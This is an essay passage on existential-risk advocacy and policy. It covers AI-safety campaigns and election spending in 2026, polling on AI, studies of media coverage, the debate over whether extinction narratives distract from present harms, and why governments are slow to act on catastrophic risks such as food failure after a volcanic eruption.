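Advocacy about AI followed a similar path, from warnings by insiders to public campaigns. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including AI researchers and company heads. In May, leading AI scientists and the chief executives of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

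The demands then became stricter and the signatories more varied. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* mentions that the Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and an adviser to the Pope were among those who called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public supported building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, but signing takes a minute, so the rise from 30,000 is weak evidence of a larger movement.

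Street protest has been small by comparison. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, holds lawful demonstrations, while Stop AI in San Francisco has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In their first two years, these groups typically drew dozens of people. CND and the Committee of 100 were similarly split between lawful protest and civil disobedience, but they drew much larger crowds.

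The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest research groups, also changed course in January 2024, when it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought that research on making AI safe had gone too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments halted development. They also thought that politicians and the public had become more willing to listen since the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, and Nate Soares, its president, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. David Moss had wondered whether people had less time for new ideas, and this is a documented case of an institute doing more advocacy by doing less research.

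### Campaign money

By 2026 the largest sums were going into elections. In 2022, effective altruists had backed Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress and lost. Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for an AI safety bill, raised $1.2 million on the first day of his congressional campaign in October 2025. Transformer reported that this was probably a record for a House candidate and connected it to LessWrong posts urging readers to donate.

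Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, then joined in on both sides. According to Fortune (2026), those favouring AI safety spent $19 million to support Bores, and Leading the Future, a group tied to OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent $8 million against him. Bores lost the primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had no large AI backer and promised to pursue the same AI regulation.

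The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, one of the groups on Bores's side. That is about as much as private donors give to all nuclear issues in a year. But the donation is an imperfect measure of existential-risk advocacy, because Public First Action campaigns for AI safeguards in general and the resulting laws would regulate Anthropic itself.

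Meanwhile, the opposing group Leading the Future, which had started in 2025 with more than $100 million, received no donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Some safety campaigners also turned from persuading politicians to threatening them. In an October letter, the group Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

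### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures. He also judged that safety groups had "won big" and industry groups had failed.

That second judgement needs some caution. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, found that candidates from both networks' primary campaigns won in November, and that both networks largely stayed out of the general election. The industry side's clearest defeat was in South Carolina, where a group close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost. Another group, Tomorrow Together, won all six races in which it backed supporters of AI regulation.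 But groups can choose races they expect to win, and it was a strong year for Democrats, so a good record is weak evidence that their money or message made the difference.

Local votes on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, produced the most lopsided results. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that residents backed restrictions or rejected a project in 44 of 45 votes. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Most of the campaigns were about electricity bills, noise and the local environment, so they show hostility to the industry rather than fear of extinction.

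In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth largest driver of the election result. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement and has good reason to claim a victory, says it is hard to tell how far catastrophic risks influenced votes.

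### What Americans tell pollsters

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys about AI, excluding any that people could sign up for themselves. The questions differed, but all five surveys found more people negative than positive about AI.

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when 9% were more excited than concerned. The 2021 question used slightly different wording, so the comparison is not exact. Most of the increase among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, but concern among younger adults has kept rising and reached 55% in 2026.

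Answers about human survival depend heavily on the question. In September 2026 the pollster Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. In October a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post asked whether various risks from AI were high. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, the answers were:

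| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The two polls are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably be very concerned without calling the risk high. Roser fairly describes the 73% as believing that AI might threaten humanity's survival, but that doesn't mean three-quarters of Americans expect it to. A third of the public is still a remarkable share for an idea that few people outside a small circle discussed twenty years ago. But extinction came last on the list, and Democrats (40%) were much more likely than Republicans (24%) to rate the risk as high.

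### Research, events or new products?

The best measurements of what draws attention come from the months around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before the release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's summary gives the increase as tenfold. Journalists also linked AI with danger more often and quoted more experts and political leaders.

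Some of the increase may come from the team's use of Google to find the articles, since Google may favour recent ones. The later six months also included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and most of May 2023, so the team does not claim that ChatGPT alone caused the change. Earlier studies found that coverage of AI had already begun to climb steeply around 2014 to 2016.

Press coverage of AI can grow without becoming more fearful. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press: From concern to optimism* covers 1,466 news items, 69% of them from the last two years of the study period, after ChatGPT's release. As the subtitle indicates, the tone became more optimistic.

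People who already worried about AI also reacted to ChatGPT. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study that David Harket posted on LessWrong, analysed 884 of the forum's posts on AI risk from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. Harket's group distinguished "abstract" risks, such as a superintelligence that kills everyone while pursuing some trivial goal, from "tangible" ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. The group wrote 32 model sentences for each kind of risk and used a program to measure how closely each post resembled them. The program's classifications matched the group's on 34 of 40 test posts.

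The share of posts mainly about tangible risks rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after ChatGPT's release. Because many posts mix the two kinds of risk, the group also placed each post on a scale between them and left out the least certain cases. On that stricter measure, the average moved 0.41 standard deviations toward tangible risks, a moderate change. The shift after GPT-4 was smaller, at 0.29, and disappeared when the group kept only the clearest posts. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so this was a change of emphasis within one community rather than a split. The study has no comparison forum, so it cannot rule out that the discussion was already moving in that direction.

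Single events can also draw attention quickly. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within a day, at least 22 elected leaders responded with calls for regulation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Researchers had published similar warnings for years, but Coxon's had the advantage of coming from an insider who was giving up his job, two months before an election.

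Releases and events seem to determine when people pay attention, and new research has a much weaker record of starting public interest. The research on nuclear winter came out after the largest anti-nuclear rallies. Concern about AI among Americans over 30 rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, before the steepest increase in AI safety papers at the main conferences, so interest in AI may have led to more research rather than the other way around.

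Researchers have more influence over what the public hears once it is paying attention. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers and found that academics wrote 31 and politicians wrote 14. The 2023 letters also worked this way, since they presented decades-old arguments to the public when ChatGPT had made AI front-page news.

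### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers think this advocacy does damage. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues at the DAIR Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, responded to the pause letter by arguing that people should concentrate on harms AI already causes. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial made a similar case, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. El Louadi adds that such narratives send money and political attention to the wrong problems and lead people to accept present harms as necessary to avoid a future apocalypse.

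These critics could be right about the public, institutions, or both. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about the public in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different risks.

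The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this difference was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

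The participants were volunteers from Prolific, a site for paid studies, so their average ratings may differ from the public's. This matters less for the comparison between groups, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. A greater limitation is that reading five headlines in one sitting may have little in common with reading alarming news for years.

The experiments cannot test the claim about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes this point and notes that funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions. Ministers have limited time and foundations have fixed budgets, so one concern can displace another in these institutions even if voters can hold both.

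*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques the institutional argument step by step. Critics who make this argument often say that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and gives technology executives more influence. The paper argues that ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the talk of extinction. It also questions whether more investment must draw attention away from present harms, but acknowledges that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could have that effect.

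Newspaper coverage shows that present harms are still part of public debate. Bruinsma and colleagues found that Swedish opinion pieces put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, when extinction became a common topic. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the press gives misuse and misinformation more prominence than researchers do. The shift on LessWrong offers critics limited reassurance, because the "tangible" risks discussed there were mostly malware and weapons, and critics such as Gebru are at least as worried about unfair treatment by systems already in use.

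This evidence goes against the claim that existential-risk advocacy distracts the public, but it doesn't show whether governments and foundations changed what they spend money on. Nobody appears to have tested that properly. A proper test would compare how their spending on problems such as biased hiring software changed after 2023 with how their spending changed on similar problems unrelated to AI.

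## The case that action lags behind ideas

Some people think existential-risk research already has enough ideas and that progress depends on acting on them. They argue that researchers have identified measures that would reduce the danger and that governments could afford, but that few governments have adopted them. They conclude that putting existing ideas into practice would do more good than producing new ones.

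When few countries have adopted a set of protective measures, even a large improvement in the measures achieves little unless it persuades more governments to act. Suppose the measures would prevent 40% of the deaths in a global catastrophe if every country adopted them, but only countries with 5% of the world's people have done so. The measures would then prevent about 2% of the deaths (0.4 × 0.05). Research that increased their effectiveness to 60% would raise that share to 3%, while extending the original measures to half the world's people would raise it to 20%.

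"Uptake" can mean that governments mention a risk, accept an obligation to deal with it, spend money on it, or measurably reduce it. Mentions are the easiest to count and the least informative. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson (2020) found only 97 references to existential risks in the United Nations' digital library, of which 67 (69%) were to nuclear war. That attention has not removed the danger. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) expected the risk of nuclear war to rise over the following decade.

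### Food after a disaster that blocks the sun

National plans for feeding people through years of dim sunlight are a good test of the argument, because researchers have worked on this problem since 2015 and made specific proposals. Jehn and colleagues summarise the advice that governments should keep international food trade going, build up storage and distribution, write a national food security strategy, set up a task force on extreme risks to the food supply, and fund research on how to bring emergency foods into use quickly. RAND's assessment separately lists food stockpiles among the ways to recover from a nuclear war.

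Governments therefore have somewhere to start, but two of these proposals show the limits of the claim that the measures are already known. One is to do research on emergency foods. The other is to keep trade open, which no government can do alone because exporting countries may ban sales abroad when their own people are hungry.

Jehn and colleagues call the necessary investments relatively modest compared with the potential benefits, but give no budget. The cost depends mostly on whether a government wants a plan or a stockpile. A planning unit of 50 people might cost $10 million a year. In a 2023 summary of their work on national risk assessments, Boyd and Wilson put the chance of an eruption somewhere in the world on the scale of Tambora in 1815 at 1 in 625 a year. That comes to almost 5% over 30 years. Such an eruption could devastate global agriculture. At those odds, the unit would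 pay for itself if its plans avoided $6.25 billion of losses in such an eruption, or $125 per person in a country of 50 million.

Planning is clearly affordable, but a stockpile costs far more, and one large enough to last through the whole disaster may be unaffordable. A person needs roughly 220 kg of grain a year, so at $300 a tonne, a year's supply for 50 million people would cost about $3.3 billion before storage costs. A disaster lasting several years would require several times as much, and buying that much grain quickly would raise prices for poorer countries.

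### What national risk assessments leave out

The evidence that such plans are mostly missing is indirect. Many governments produce a national risk assessment, which ranks the dangers they should prepare for. Boyd and Wilson examined five and found that they included few global catastrophic risks, if any. Norway's assessment mentions in one sentence that a large eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but doesn't discuss the effects on the rest of the world. Kevin Kohler's analysis of nine assessments, also from 2023, found the same gap.

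Assessments often exclude unlikely events and look less than five years ahead, which helps to explain the omission. The European Commission recommends that governments look at least 25 to 35 years ahead and include any risk whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of national income, however rare. Boyd and Wilson point out that every global catastrophic risk would meet these criteria.

Governments also tend to present their results in a coloured grid, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. In Boyd and Wilson's worked example, two risks fall in the same high-priority corner even though one has 20 times the expected deaths of the other. When they varied the assumptions behind the ranking, such as the time horizon and whether to plan for the worst case, the order of the risks changed in seven of eight analyses. A minister who sees only the finished grid therefore cannot tell how much it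 depends on officials' earlier choices.

Britain has similar problems. Hilton told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the country's risk assessment did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. He based this partly on interviews with twelve civil servants.

A country with an incomplete risk assessment may still have a food plan. Its government may store grain for ordinary shortages or keep its emergency plans secret. Most countries probably have no plan for a loss of sunlight, but nobody appears to have surveyed them.

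### Where governments have acted

The main evidence against the claim of inaction is an American law, a United Nations agreement, the search for asteroids, and new institutions and laws on AI. These measures differ in how far they go beyond mentioning a risk.

| Action | Mention | Obligation | Money | Measured reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (2022) | Yes | To assess the risks and plan for people's basic needs | Paid for an assessment, but no dedicated fund | None |
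| UN Pact for the Future (2024) | Yes | Not legally binding | None identified | None |
| Asteroid detection | Yes | NASA must search for them | Surveys and a test of deflection | Yes |
| AI safety institutes and laws | Yes | On some AI developers | Staff and testing | None |

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is the most ambitious of these measures on paper. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk within a year of 23 December 2022 and every ten years thereafter. RAND wrote its assessment to meet this requirement. It came out around the end of October 2024, according to a post from the think tank AEI, about ten months after the deadline. Congress wanted expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years. RAND's summary gives likelihoods for some hazards but no combined figure, and the report has a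 section on why the team did not focus on probabilities.

The law's planning requirements matter more for food. The U.S. Code also requires the Secretary to add an annex to federal emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Officials must assume that much of the country's infrastructure has failed, that state governments can barely function and that the armed forces are too busy to help. They must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the law sets no deadline for the annex itself, so the other two deadlines don't apply until the Secretary adds it.

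Nobody appears to have published an account of whether the annex exists. Food would plainly be one of the basic needs, but the law's list of five sectors that a catastrophe might disable omits agriculture. The law also gives the Secretary almost no new authority. The bill as introduced, U.S. Congress' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have created an interagency committee to work on these risks, but the final version only requires the Secretary to coordinate the assessment with senior officials from those agencies.

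The political setting has since become less favourable. The Secretary shares these duties with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). *The FEMA Act of 2025* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records that President Trump called for the dissolution of FEMA in its current form on the fourth day of his second term. The *National Resilience Strategy* (White House, June 2026) says that the government should base its estimates on "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". It mentions neither the 2022 law nor food, though it tells states to establish reliable stockpiles. It also promises a National Risk Register, which would be an obvious place to list a large eruption or a nuclear winter if officials consider those scenarios realistic.

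World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future at a United Nations summit in September 2024. Jehn and colleagues welcome it because it explicitly mentions existential risks and supports global governance of long-term risks. They also say that, as of mid-2025, much of it was still at the planning stage and governments had not meaningfully put it into practice. For now, the Pact is mainly evidence that governments are willing to acknowledge existential risks.

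Asteroid defence is the clearest success. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres across, and in 2022 the agency changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. In its assessment, RAND still classes deflection as experimental, but expects the risk from asteroids and comets to stay level or fall.

Asteroids are also unusual because astronomers can quantify what their work achieves. RAND estimates that an object about 3 km across, large enough to cause global devastation, hits the Earth about once every ten million years. That is a chance of 1 in 100,000 per century. If astronomers have found 95% of such objects and none of those is on course to hit within a century, the estimated risk falls to 1 in 2 million. The estimate falls, even though no asteroid has been moved, because most of the original risk came from not knowing where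 these objects were.

According to the World Academy of Art and Science, the Global Challenges Foundation's latest report found coordinated international responses to asteroids but nothing comparable for tipping points in the climate and other Earth systems, though the foundation considers tipping points the higher risk.

Governments have moved quickly on AI, starting from almost nothing in 2022. Britain set up a public institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and it was still testing them in late 2026 under the name AI Security Institute. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

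*Solutions for frontier AI safety*, a 2026 paper, calls the efforts of governments and others insufficient for the most extreme risks, though it also promotes its own plan for international cooperation. That judgement would be hard to prove or disprove. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can say how much a law or a test has reduced the risk.

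### Why action may be slow

*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, by the legal scholar Wiener (2016), offers an explanation for inaction that would hold even if the research were good. In a "tragedy of the commons", each fisher gains by catching more fish, until the stock collapses. Societies can learn from such failures and agree on limits. Wiener's "uncommons" are catastrophes so rare that people have no experience to learn from, and he identifies three reasons why people neglect them.

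People judge danger by the examples they remember, and no one remembers an existential catastrophe. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, an effect called mass numbing. The threat of punishment does little to deter careless decisions, because a large enough catastrophe could destroy the courts and governments that would hold anyone responsible.

The food case is a good example. Nobody alive remembers Tambora. At odds of 1 in 625 a year, a minister who serves for five years has a 99% chance of leaving office before a similar eruption. A minister who paid for a food plan would hear complaints about the cost and probably never get credit for the plan.

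If Wiener is right, governments will act mainly after disasters, and people who work in policy say that they do. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. In late 2019, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, one of them, an adviser to governments, feared that the world would take pandemics seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 2001.

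Most of the 16 people Nathan and Hyams interviewed doubted that existing policies were adequate. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think about anything but the next task. Another said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as an unpredictable exception. Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and further recommendations, so the group may not be typical, and none was chosen for working on food.

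The interviews suggest a useful distinction between risks that governments overlook and risks where their interests conflict. A country may have no food plan because no ministry is responsible for making one, and one official could change that. One interviewee described persuading a congressional aide to alter a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research even though the aide's boss didn't really care about the subject. An agreement not to ban food exports in a famine would be much harder to get, because each government would have to weigh foreigners' needs alongside those of its own voters.

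Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about these rare risks, the reverse of the usual pattern with familiar dangers. Recent polls on AI complicate this, since large majorities of Americans say they are concerned. Still, Wiener doesn't think every expert warning deserves action. Precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so governments have to compare the risks carefully first.

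### The view that governments need better research

Some of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees gave a different reason for inaction. They said researchers' advice is hard to use. An AI policymaker said it was difficult to have a meaningful conversation "when talking in very general terms". Another interviewee said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury wants to know what the word means and what return it will get, and there is no standard answer.

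The field's vocabulary can hinder action. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. A paper published by the Government of Canada (2023) presents longtermism as the philosophical foundation for many of the people who warn about these risks. An official who rejects longtermism might conclude that the risks can be ignored. Boyd and Wilson argue that governments don't need this philosophy, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive today would rank these risks near the top.

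That argument works only if someone can estimate the probabilities. Farber (2022) explains in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that cost-benefit analysis is much harder when nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster with reasonable confidence, as often happens with unprecedented or very rare events. The blogger titotal says in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that every estimate of existential risk involves some invented numbers. RAND found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. Even official figures for better-studied hazards can change a lot. Switzerland put the yearly chance of one kind of severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020.

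A cautious treasury official could reasonably refuse to spend billions on the basis of such figures. The dispute over soot from a nuclear war also leaves open how far harvests would fall and for how long, which anyone deciding how much grain to store needs to know. *Democratising Risk* adds that abstract definitions can hide moral assumptions, which then influence the policies researchers recommend. Governments may therefore have good reasons to hesitate as well as bad ones.

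Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, though. According to RAND's assessment, there is strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, and national risk assessments already included pandemics before 2020. Yet Kohler found that Covid-19 was worse than the most severe pandemic in most of the assessments he studied. Similarly, Nathan and Hyams point out that many senior officials accept climate science but still don't act decisively.

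Comparing asteroids with volcanoes suggests that action also depends on having a practical remedy. RAND estimates that supereruptions occur about every 15,000 years, which makes them several hundred times more frequent than impacts by 3 km asteroids. The geological evidence for both is good, but NASA can look for asteroids and perhaps deflect them, whereas RAND knows of no credible way to prevent an eruption. Governments could still prepare for the effects of one, but no agency equivalent to NASA is in charge of food planning.

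If that is right, some new ideas would increase uptake, though they would be less striking than those that made the field famous. For example, in 2025 researchers introduced the term "global catastrophic food failure" for a worldwide food shortfall of at least 5% lasting for years. They chose the threshold because a loss of that size would plausibly overwhelm many governments' ordinary measures. A ministry can compare a 5% shortfall with its own reserves, which it can't do with "existential risk". Jehn and colleagues likewise recommend more concrete scenarios and metrics.

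RAND combines the two views, recommending that governments make plans where the evidence is adequate, fund research where it isn't, and adapt their planning to uncertainties that research won't resolve. For food, this would mean appointing a task force and writing a plan now, and waiting for better evidence before buying several years' worth of grain.

### Could weak uptake reduce research?

If governments ignore researchers' advice, donors may stop paying for more of it, and researchers may turn to campaigning or leave for fields where somebody listens. Weak uptake would then slow research even if plenty of ideas remained to be found. Government action can also lead to more research, as when the American law of 2022 led directly to RAND's assessment, and RAND then recommended a larger programme of federally funded research.

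There is little evidence so far that weak uptake has held research back. Publications multiplied after 2010 while most governments were doing little about these risks. The recent cuts at ALLFED could be an early sign that donors are discouraged, but the collapse of FTX and competition from AI explain the cuts at least as well.

If weak uptake reduces research, funding and staff should fall after governments reject or abandon proposals, and donors should have recorded the lack of results as a reason for ending grants. An earlier fall would suggest another cause. Comparing interviews with researchers who left the field and those who stayed would also help.

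A stronger test would compare similar proposals that succeeded or failed for reasons unrelated to their quality. For example, two groups might each persuade a government to draft a food plan, and one plan might lapse because an unexpected election brings in new ministers. With enough such cases across countries, researchers could compare the groups' funding, staff and publications five years later. If the groups whose plans lapsed produced less, that would be good evidence that weak uptake discourages research. If they didn't, other causes of a slowdown, such as exhaustion or competition for money, would become more likely.
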